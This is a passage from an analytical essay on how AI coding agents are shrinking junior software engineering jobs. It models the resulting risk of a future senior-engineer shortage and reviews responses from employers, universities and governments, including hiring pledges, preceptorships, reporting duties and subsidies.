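The gain shrinks slowly at first as the ratio falls below *e*. These figures also hold the senior's output fixed. If AI doubled that output while the ratio fell to 1.5, the employer would gain more than it did before AI. Garicano (2025) points out in *AI and the Future of Talent* that fixed costs make a collapse more likely. If recruiting and settling in a junior costs half of the original gain, training stops paying at a ratio of about 1.25.

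AI therefore helps training when what seniors can do with its help grows faster than what it can do alone. A firm would have to track both quantities to apply this rule, according to *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Martinez, 2026), an article based on an interview with Rayo. Software firms would struggle to do this, because counts of commits or lines of code are poor measures of the value of a senior's judgement.

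### Who learns from whom

Training can deteriorate even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which everyone spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. Experts differ in skill, and a novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they work with. Each expert can run one project with a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks better than novices would, and novices do the rest. Every project needs more than one novice, so there are too few novices for every expert to run a project, and the least skilled experts run none.

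Novices accept lower pay to work with better experts because they will earn more later. They have no savings and can't borrow, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing. The best experts have more applicants than places even when they pay nothing. Each of these experts trains several novices, so the best skills become more common with every generation. If each active expert has *n* novices, output eventually grows by a factor of *n*^*θ* per generation, where *θ* is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

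If AI takes over some routine tasks, output rises at once, partly because machines do those tasks better. The best experts also need fewer novices, and the remaining novices go to less skilled experts who can now run their own projects. But these novices learn less, so they have less to teach when they become experts in the next period. In Ide's numerical example, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2, and growth per generation falls from 30% to 10%.

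| Periods after automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

The discount rate Ide uses suggests that a period lasts about ten years, so the economy would be better off for roughly three decades before the losses begin. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from software or any other industry. The best experts ignore the later losses because novices can't pay them to keep the positions that automation removes. If people value future income highly enough, automation does more harm than good.

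Ide cites evidence that first jobs matter for years. Economists who graduated in weak job markets started at lower-ranked institutions and later published less. Young people in Spain whose first job was at a larger firm had persistently higher earnings. Neither finding concerns AI, and the studies of junior hiring don't follow the people turned away by firms that adopted AI, so nobody knows whether they ended up with worse teachers or left the field. If they joined weaker engineering teams, training would get worse even though employment figures looked healthy.

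In the model, novices learn only from their mentor, although Ide also examines versions in which people improve by themselves. Machines in the model never do the experts' own work, so it doesn't cover the case where agents become as good as senior engineers.

In the model, AI improves training if it leads the best experts to take on more novices. It can do this by creating new tasks that only people can do, or by freeing enough of an expert's time to run more projects. Suppose a senior engineer runs a project with four juniors, and agents reduce the need to three, so one junior has to go elsewhere. If agents also save the senior enough time to run a second such project, the senior needs six juniors. This can happen only if the machines are much more productive than novices and the novices' remaining work doesn't take up most of the senior's attention. At the company He and colleagues studied,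 the load on each reviewer doubled, so seniors there probably had little time for a second group of juniors.

The effect on training also depends on which tasks agents take over. Automating work that teaches juniors nothing doesn't harm their training, and a senior engineer with fewer juniors may teach each of them better.

### Experience as a stock

Catalini and colleagues describe the same danger as the "Missing Junior Loop". They treat human experience as a stock, *S*, which grows as people study and practise and shrinks as old experience is lost. Its change over time is

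*δ* × *E*^*γ* × (*P* + *σQ*)^(1 − *γ*) − *dS*.

Here *E* is time spent on education, *P* is practice on real work and *Q* is practice in simulations. The realism of the simulations, *σ*, runs from 0 to 1, and *γ* is the importance of education relative to practice. The speed of learning is *δ*, and the rate of loss is *d*.

Education and practice multiply each other, so someone with no practice gains no experience however long they study. If the two matter equally and agents take over 90% of the practice, the flow of new experience falls by 68%. If practice matters four times as much as education, it falls by 84%. Replacing the lost hours with simulations half as useful as real work would limit the 68% fall to 26%. But beginners would pay for this practice, whereas juniors earned a salary while they learned.

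Experienced people may also help to automate their own jobs. When a senior engineer corrects an agent, the correction leaves a record of their judgement, which AI developers can use to train better agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". This automation would reduce the demand for senior engineers while the loss of junior work reduces the supply, so the two effects could cancel out in the labour market. Catalini and colleagues still consider the combination dangerous, because fewer people would be able to check what agents do.

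### A field with 1,000 senior engineers

When a shortage would begin depends on how many senior engineers leave each year, how many juniors start, and how long juniors take to become senior. Suppose a field has 1,000 senior engineers and 5% leave each year. If 50 juniors start each year and become senior after five years, the number of seniors stays the same.

If firms halve the intake of juniors to 25 a year, nothing happens to the number of seniors for five years, because the juniors already in training keep arriving. After that, 25 people a year replace the 50 who leave. The number of seniors in year *t* is

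500 + 500 × 0.95^(*t* − 5).

It falls to about 887 by year 10 and 799 by year 15, and eventually approaches 500, at which point 5% of seniors is 25 people a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake halved | 1,000 | 887 | 799 | 732 | 500 |
| Only 4% of seniors leave each year | 1,046 | 968 | 905 | 853 | 625 |
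| Training takes three years | 1,033 | 912 | 819 | 747 | 500 |
| Firms take on 75 juniors a year after year 10 | 1,000 | 887 | 799 | 958 | 1,500 |

Later retirement helps most in the first 15 years because it keeps people who already have the skills. Faster training makes existing juniors senior sooner, but that is a one-off gain, and the field still ends up with half as many seniors. Faster training would be more valuable once firms wanted to restore the number of seniors, because new recruits would become useful two years earlier.

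Higher pay for scarce seniors could quickly draw former engineers back into the field. If ten a year returned after year 10, the field would have about 845 seniors in year 15 instead of 799. Higher pay would also attract beginners, but even if firms then tripled their intake from 25 to 75, the extra recruits would not add to the number of seniors before year 16. The field would get back to 1,000 seniors in about year 22, and would later have too many unless firms cut hiring again.

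Halving the intake is probably a larger cut than has happened so far, since employment of US developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20% by mid-2025. A 20% cut in the intake would leave 955 seniors in year 10 and 920 in year 15. Some firms have cut much more. In Raymond and Dillon's study, the arrival of Copilot reduced junior hiring by roughly 40%.

A fall in the number of senior engineers causes a shortage only if demand for them doesn't fall as much. Suppose the intake halves and demand for seniors falls by 2% a year. In year 10, firms would want 817 seniors and 887 would be available, and there would never be a shortage. If demand instead grew by 2% a year because cheaper software brought in more work, firms would want 1,219 seniors in year 10, and more than a quarter of those positions would be unfilled.

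### Freezes and hiring surges

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model how firms might overcorrect. Firms have a fixed amount of work and divide it between juniors and seniors, who are more productive. Some juniors become senior each period, and some people at both levels leave. In the long run, the number of juniors per senior has to be

*d*ₕ / [*q*(1 − *d*ₗ)],

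where *d*ₕ and *d*ₗ are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each period, and *q* is the chance that a junior learns enough to become senior. Productivity doesn't appear in this formula. AI that makes people more productive reduces the total number of workers but eventually leaves the ratio unchanged. AI that helps juniors learn faster permanently reduces the number of juniors each senior needs.

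The route to that long-run state can be rough. The next table works through one of Friebel and colleagues' simulations, in which AI makes seniors 73% more productive and juniors only 2%:

| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| In the end | 29 | 30 |

In period 1, the seniors can do nearly all the work, so firms almost stop using juniors. By period 2, many seniors have left and few juniors are ready to replace them, so firms hire a large new group. Friebel and colleagues call the people who arrive during the freeze a "lost cohort". People who arrive just after the freeze benefit from the shortage it caused.

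The swings are this large because 41% of seniors leave each period, a loss that would take about ten years at the 5% rate in the earlier example. In the simplest version of the model, firms can also hire any senior from the open market at a wage that doesn't rise during the shortage. If seniors trained inside a firm are more productive there than outsiders, a freeze also lowers the firm's value. That gives firms with unusual or old systems a stronger reason than most to keep training.

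### Whether AI will do senior work first

All these models assume that people will keep doing senior work. The strongest argument against worrying about a shortage is that AI may take over that work before the missing juniors would have become senior. Employment of young developers began to fall in 2023. If training takes five years, the number of new seniors should start to fall around 2028. Year 10 of the cohort example corresponds to about 2033.

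Some forecasters expect AI to take over much of software engineering well before then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's middle estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by mid-2026 the group had shortened its timelines slightly more.

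This milestone alone would not make senior engineers unnecessary. If AI contributed 70% of a company's software output and engineers 30%, the company would give up the engineers if it had to choose, but it would much rather keep both.

The forecast also concerns a leading AI company, which is likely to adopt agents sooner than most employers. A bank, by contrast, has old code in its payment system, and regulators and customers who can't tolerate failures. Garicano argued in a conversation published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that people who see AI mainly in coding may overestimate how easily other organisations can adapt to it.

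Agents still need experienced people. Even in the Bun rewrite, where agents wrote the code, it took a senior engineer's judgement to catch bad workarounds. But there would be a large shortage of senior engineers only if AI left most of the demand for them intact until the early 2030s. That seems unlikely, because agents went from suggesting lines of code to rewriting whole programs in about four years. A smaller shortage, in the kinds of work where agents improve most slowly, is more plausible.

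### If AI stalls, advances slowly or advances fast

If AI stalls at its late-2026 level, agents will keep doing routine junior work, and firms will still need people to choose designs, review risky changes and handle failures. The cohort arithmetic would then apply almost directly, and growing demand for software could make the shortage worse. Senior pay would rise, making it more attractive both to train engineers and to poach them from other firms. Firms would probably start hiring juniors again, but too late to prevent several years of shortage.

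Slow progress would create a different problem, because the level of skill juniors need would keep rising while they trained. *The AI Becker problem* describes a "supervision threshold" between people who can oversee AI and those who only compete with it. For example, if engineering tasks were ranked by difficulty from 0 to 100, AI might be able to do those up to 50, and a junior might reach 60 after five years. If AI improved by one point a year, it would be at 55 when the junior finished, and the training would have been useful. If it improved by three points a year, it would be at 65, and the junior would have trained for work that agents already did.

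Firms and students might then give up on training even though the hardest work still needed people. The most experienced engineers would become scarcer and better paid, while mid-level engineers lost work to agents. This shortage could be hidden in a count of all senior engineers, since the field might have too many people with ordinary experience and too few who could find faults that agents had missed.

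If AI can do senior work before the early 2030s, employers will probably not need the senior engineers who were never trained. Existing senior engineers would be in trouble, because agents would compete with them too. Human experts could still keep some work if computing power remained scarce. In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, Garicano (2025) draws on a model by Ide and Talamàs to explain that using scarce computing power on one problem means leaving another unsolved, so people remain worth employing even beside very strong AI. That reason to employ people would disappear if computing became almost free and AI could work alone. If AI were just as capable but could only advise people, a novice with AI could do nearly what an expert does, and a shortage of experienced engineers would matter little.

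Firms have to decide how many juniors to hire before they know how many senior engineers they will need. Training more people than they need wastes several years of pay and of the juniors' time. Stopping too early takes longer to fix, because a firm that resumes training in 2030 would not have new seniors until about 2035. Each firm can still hope to hire seniors trained elsewhere, so it has little reason to protect the whole field from that delay.

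## What employers, students and governments are doing

Agents have given firms less commercial reason to hire junior engineers, and a firm that trains them anyway may lose them to a rival. Some employers are still hiring more beginners, and a few are changing how they select and teach them. Students have begun to turn away from computing, and governments rely mostly on training and redundancy schemes that predate agents. Most of these responses are meant to keep firms hiring beginners or to give beginners experience they would otherwise lose to agents, and almost none would stop agents from doing junior tasks.

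### Hiring pledges

IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple entry-level hiring that year, including for software developers, although in 2023 it had expected to pause hiring for jobs that AI could replace (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). IBM says the plan covers the United States. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said that "the well simply dries up" in three to five years if firms stop hiring beginners.

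IBM pledged to multiply its entry-level hiring but didn't give a starting number, so the pledge could mean a few hundred jobs or many thousands. IBM also counts career changers and people returning to work as entry-level. It doesn't appear to have published the number of people hired since.

Other technology firms have made similar announcements:

| Firm | Plan | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 1,000 recruits | Graduates and interns |
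| Cognizant | 5,000 engineers and 10,000 "business operators" by the end of 2026 | Largely its graduate recruits |
| Dropbox | Programmes 25% larger | Graduates and interns |
| Shopify | Over 1,000 a year, up from about 100 | Interns |
| Cloudflare | Up to 1,111 in 2026 | Interns |

Salesforce says the new recruits will work on its agent products, but it has made cuts elsewhere in the company. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that because of its AI agents it would not hire more software developers or service agents in its 2026 financial year, and that it had reduced customer support from 9,000 people to 5,000 (Fortune, 2026). Cognizant, which sells technology services, employs most of its staff in India, so its target, which UNLEASH (2026) reported in July, may do little for American graduates.

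By early October 2026, Cloudflare had taken on more than 750 interns in 48 teams, according to its *One year later* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the goal it set in *Help build the future*, by Russell, Knecht and Cheong. Cloudflare also cut about 1,100 jobs that year, but its chief executive wrote in a post on X, quoted by The Stack, that the layoff affected very few engineers.

An internship gives a beginner some experience but doesn't replace a junior job. If each of the 750 interns stayed for three months, together they worked about as much time as 190 people employed all year. The scheme adds to the supply of future senior engineers only if Cloudflare or another firm then hires the interns permanently.

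### Redesigned junior jobs

LaMoreaux said that AI can do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, so firms have to "rewrite every job". She said a junior developer at IBM used to code for 34 hours a week and now spends time working with clients, marketing or building new products. Fortune (2026) also reports that junior human resources staff, who used to answer every question themselves, now step in when a chatbot needs help.

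The figure of 34 hours of coding a week is hard to believe for junior developers in general. It would fill 85% of a 40-hour week, but Microsoft's developers spent only 11% of their time coding in 2024, and the new graduates whom Begel and Simon observed at the company also spent most of their time on other work. If IBM's juniors were at all similar, less of the old job has disappeared than LaMoreaux suggests.

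A junior engineer who meets clients learns what software the clients need, which helps in directing agents. But client meetings don't teach why a database fails under heavy use. Redesigned jobs keep beginners employed but may still leave a firm short of engineers who can find faults its agents miss.

### Preceptors

Russinovich and Hanselman address learning more directly. They want firms to pair juniors with "preceptors", senior engineers who are trained to teach and formally responsible for the juniors' progress. LeadDev traces the idea to Hanselman's wife, who went through such a scheme as a student nurse.

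In Russinovich and Hanselman's design, each preceptor works with three to five juniors on a real product team for at least a year. The juniors join in prompting, debugging and reviewing, and the preceptor explains judgements that senior engineers usually keep to themselves. A special mode of the coding assistant asks the junior questions before it writes any code, and the preceptor reads the chat logs to find gaps in understanding. The firm accepts that juniors will reduce its output at first.

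Microsoft has started an internal programme along these lines with Carnegie Mellon University, called PRAISE, which it announced in *What will new developers do when AI writes the code?* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in showing that people can learn engineering with its coding assistants. In November, Hanselman discussed the programme with a Carnegie Mellon academic and a junior Microsoft engineer in *AI Preceptorships with CMU's Dr Michael Hilton and Julia Gao*. The programme is too new to show whether its juniors become senior engineers, or how long that takes.

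Experiments on learning give the design some support. School pupils whose AI acted like a tutor avoided most of the harm that ordinary GPT-4 did to other pupils' exam results, but they learned no more than pupils without AI. Having seniors read the chat logs could backfire, because juniors who know this may take their embarrassing questions to another chatbot.

Finding enough preceptors should be possible. The invented field with 1,000 senior engineers needs 50 new juniors a year to keep its numbers steady. If each preceptor teaches a group of three to five juniors for a year, the field needs 10 to 17 preceptors at a time, less than 2% of its seniors. Paying for them is harder. If each junior takes five hours of a preceptor's week, a preceptor with four juniors spends half of a 40-hour week teaching, and the firm pays for that time even if a rival later hires all four.

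### Whether juniors are a bargain

LaMoreaux also argued that hiring beginners makes business sense, because a firm that doesn't may have to poach mid-level staff at a 30% premium, and they take time to learn its culture. Suppose such an engineer normally earns $150,000, so the premium is $45,000 a year. If training a junior costs $60,000 more than the junior's work is worth, and half of the juniors leave once trained, each one who stays has cost $120,000. The firm recovers that in less than three years by not paying the premium. But if rivals offer its trained engineers 30% more, the firm has to match the offer or lose them, and the saving disappears.

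Supporters of hiring juniors add that these workers are used to AI and adapt quickly. Axios cites an early study in which AI helped employers train new staff quickly and reduced turnover.

Hiring data don't show employers competing for juniors, as they should be if juniors had become a bargain. The employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI was still widening in June 2026, and the German managers whom Rost and Stephany surveyed that summer expected to hire fewer beginners over the next two years. The programmer Laurie Voss cites a recruiter's estimate that senior jobs made up 71% of the growth in software job adverts between May 2025 and May 2026.

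In *A proposal*, Voss (2026) thinks juniors are still good value, since they are cheap and available while senior engineers are expensive and already employed. In Voss's view, firms avoid juniors because they can no longer tell which ones will be good. Coding tests measure skills that agents now supply, so cautious firms hire only people with a track record.

Voss cites a newsletter's finding that graduates of elite universities make up a growing share of new software hires, as one would expect if employers were using the university's name in place of a test. Hosseini and Lichtinger likewise found that junior employment fell more for graduates of mid-ranked universities than for graduates of top ones. But junior hiring began to fall in 2023, when coding tests still measured much of what juniors did, so poor tests probably didn't start the fall, though they may be prolonging it.

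### Interviews that allow AI

Large firms have begun to change how they interview engineers. According to Voss, Canva replaced its computer science fundamentals interview in 2025 with one that requires candidates to use AI. Meta lets candidates use AI in one of its two on-site coding interviews, and Google is trying out interviews that test whether candidates understand existing code. One manager at Anthropic has stopped giving coding interviews to applicants for one team.

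Shopify and Cloudflare partly avoid the problem by hiring many interns and seeing who does well. Voss objects that this is slow and expensive, and that start-ups have neither the money nor enough senior staff to supervise the interns.

Voss proposes giving each candidate two AI models. One plays a customer with a problem, and the candidate uses the other to build a solution. The customer may ask for the wrong thing or leave out an important constraint, so the interviewer can see which candidates work out what to build. Voss also wants to know whether candidates can keep a whole system in mind and notice problems in it.

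Every candidate would get the same interview, because unstructured interviews predict job performance poorly. Voss cites 2022 research by Sackett and colleagues that found a correlation between interview results and later job performance of 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones. If half of all applicants would do well in the job and the firm hires the fifth who interview best, about 61% of its recruits would do well after unstructured interviews and 74% after structured ones.

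Those correlations come from ordinary interviews, and Voss's version is still only a proposal. A model playing the customer may give one candidate a clue that it withholds from another, which would undo some of the benefit of a fixed structure. The interview also tests whether someone can find out what to build more than whether they would notice that the result is unsafe. Even a perfect test would help firms that want juniors choose among them, but it wouldn't make juniors cheaper to train, so it wouldn't persuade a firm that expects to lose money on a good one.

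### Fewer computing students

Students seem to be responding to the job market. In a survey by the Computing Research Association in autumn 2025, 62% of the university computing departments that replied said their undergraduate enrolment had fallen. The survey counted departments, so it doesn't measure how many students they lost. National Student Clearinghouse figures for the same term also showed a decline in computing enrolment, while total US enrolment grew. Some students may have chosen newer degrees in AI or data science, which can lead to the same jobs.

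The decline will do little to help people looking for a first job now. Most students who started a four-year degree in 2025 will graduate in 2029, and until then the number of graduates depends mainly on earlier intakes.

Whether lower enrolment would worsen a later shortage depends on how many juniors firms want to hire. In the invented field, firms halved their intake to 25 juniors a year. As long as at least 25 people graduate each year, firms can still fill those jobs, and lower enrolment gives each graduate a better chance of getting one.

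When firms want to hire more junior engineers again, they may find too few graduates. In the earlier example, firms raised their intake to 75 a year after year 10, and the field had 958 senior engineers by year 20. If only 40 people a year are graduating by year 10, and that number takes four years to rise, firms can hire just 40 a year until year 14, and the field has 835 senior engineers in year 20. Former students who had gone into other work could fill part of the gap, as could people who learn to program without a degree.

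Universities are also changing what they teach. In autumn 2025 Carnegie Mellon began an experimental course on AI tools for software development. *Students Put AI Coding Tools to the Test* (Williams, 2025) reports that students in the first class built something like Instagram in 13 minutes without writing any code. Such courses prepare students for the work employers now advertise. But in most of the experiments on learning, people who let AI write their code understood less of it, so a degree made up of these courses would probably leave graduates less able to check an agent's work.

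### Duties to report job cuts

Governments need data on the loss of junior jobs to respond well to it. In the US, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of it. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

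Since March 2025, New York State's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a box that employers tick if automation or other technology was a reason. In nearly a year, none of the roughly 160 companies that filed notices ticked it. In the European Union, a 1998 directive requires employers planning collective redundancies to give their reasons to workers' representatives and public authorities, but it has no requirement specific to AI.

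The main objection is that each firm decides for itself whether AI caused its layoffs. Such reports could be unreliable even when nobody lies, as with Amazon's conflicting explanations. Layoff notices also miss hiring freezes, so the invented firm of 100 engineers that stopped hiring would have had nothing to report in New York or the EU. The Senate bill does cover unfilled posts, but officials can't easily check a firm's claims about them.

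In policy proposals published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks for reporting duties that would cover AI companies, including itself, and the firms that use their products. It favours things that officials can observe directly, such as how heavily a firm uses AI. Researchers could use such data with payroll records of junior hiring to look for AI's effect without relying on the firm's explanation.

### Paying for training

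A subsidy can cover some of the training cost that firms no longer recover from juniors' work. UK employers pay no National Insurance, a payroll tax, on most of the pay of apprentices under 25. At the 15% rate in force since April 2025, this saves about £3,750 a year on a salary of £30,000, or 11% of what the apprentice would otherwise cost in pay and tax. That may be enough to justify hiring a junior whose work nearly covers the cost, but it would not be enough in the earlier example, where agents left 75% of the cost uncovered.

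In October 2025, Singapore launched traineeships of three to six months for up to 800 recent graduates, with the government paying 70% of their allowance. US policy supports students more than employers. Since July 2026, federal Pell grants, which help people on low incomes pay for education, have also covered job-training courses as short as eight weeks. Neither scheme is specific to software, and both are much shorter than the years it takes to become a senior engineer. They are more useful for helping people get a first job.

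Subsidies also pay for hiring that would have happened anyway. If a firm hired 100 apprentices with the UK tax relief but would have hired 80 without it, the government would give up £375,000 for 20 extra places, or £18,750 each.

Anthropic proposes grants for short training programmes tied to particular employers and industries. It concedes that evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, but cites research in which people on these shorter programmes earned significantly more afterwards. Beginners in software may benefit less than the participants in those studies, because the programmes place people in jobs that employers already want to fill.

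### Wage insurance and retention credits

When someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays part of the difference for a limited time. If a manager who earned $150,000 finds a job at $110,000, a scheme that covers half the loss would pay $20,000 a year. The US used to offer wage insurance to some workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade, but that programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

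Anthropic wants a version of this insurance for workers in general. It cites American evidence that the insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself by reducing unemployment benefits and raising income tax revenue. It also reports less encouraging results from Canada and Germany, which are the main argument against spending a lot on the insurance before a trial.

Anthropic also proposes multi-year tax credits for firms that adopt AI and move existing staff into substantially different roles. Such credits can preserve jobs during a shock, but they can also keep unproductive firms in business and attract fraud.

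Wage insurance and retention credits suit middle managers better than junior engineers. Someone who has never had a job has no lost wages to insure. Retention credits could hurt beginners, since a firm that earns a credit by moving a manager into an open post won't offer that post to a graduate.

### Taxes on AI use

Tax systems already treat junior engineers and AI agents differently. An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most salaries, or $7,650 on a salary of $100,000, but pays no such tax on its AI spending. A government could lower the tax on beginners' pay or tax AI.

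Neither would change the cost of agents relative to juniors much at present prices. At the company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost about $10,000 a year for each developer. A 50% levy would add $5,000, which is small compared with a junior's salary. A levy high enough to make agents more expensive than juniors would also make agents too expensive for many of the projects that only they made affordable, such as the Bun rewrite. Firms might also move the work to countries without the levy. Juniors need agents too, so the levy would raise the cost of employing them.

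Anthropic lists levies on AI use among possible ways to raise money if disruption becomes much more severe. These levies could be based on computing power, revenue or the amount of text processed. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic sells the agents at issue, and its own share of junior recruits has fallen steeply, so its proposals deserve the same scrutiny as any interested party's. Most of its early proposals would cost taxpayers money without affecting its sales. It also advises firms to redesign junior jobs around AI, which would help its business. But it says AI companies should pay their fair share if they make transformative profits. If unemployment reached about 10%, it would also support rules to slow the replacement of workers, as long as they applied to every firm.

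The proposals fall into three levels, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate:

| US unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for citizens, wage insurance, retention credits, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, payments for basic needs |
| Above past peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps with new taxes on AI or capital |

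The investment accounts would eventually cover young adults entering work, who could spend the money on retraining or moving. Anthropic admits that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who are harmed soon. The payments for basic needs would reach graduates who had looked for a first job and not found one, but only at the second level.

The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for helping junior engineers. It was still only 4.2% in June 2026, even though young people had been losing ground in jobs exposed to AI for more than three years. Anthropic suggests watching other figures too, including wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force, but these also describe the whole economy. The hiring rate of people under 26 in exposed occupations would give an earlier warning, and payroll companies already have the data to calculate it every month.
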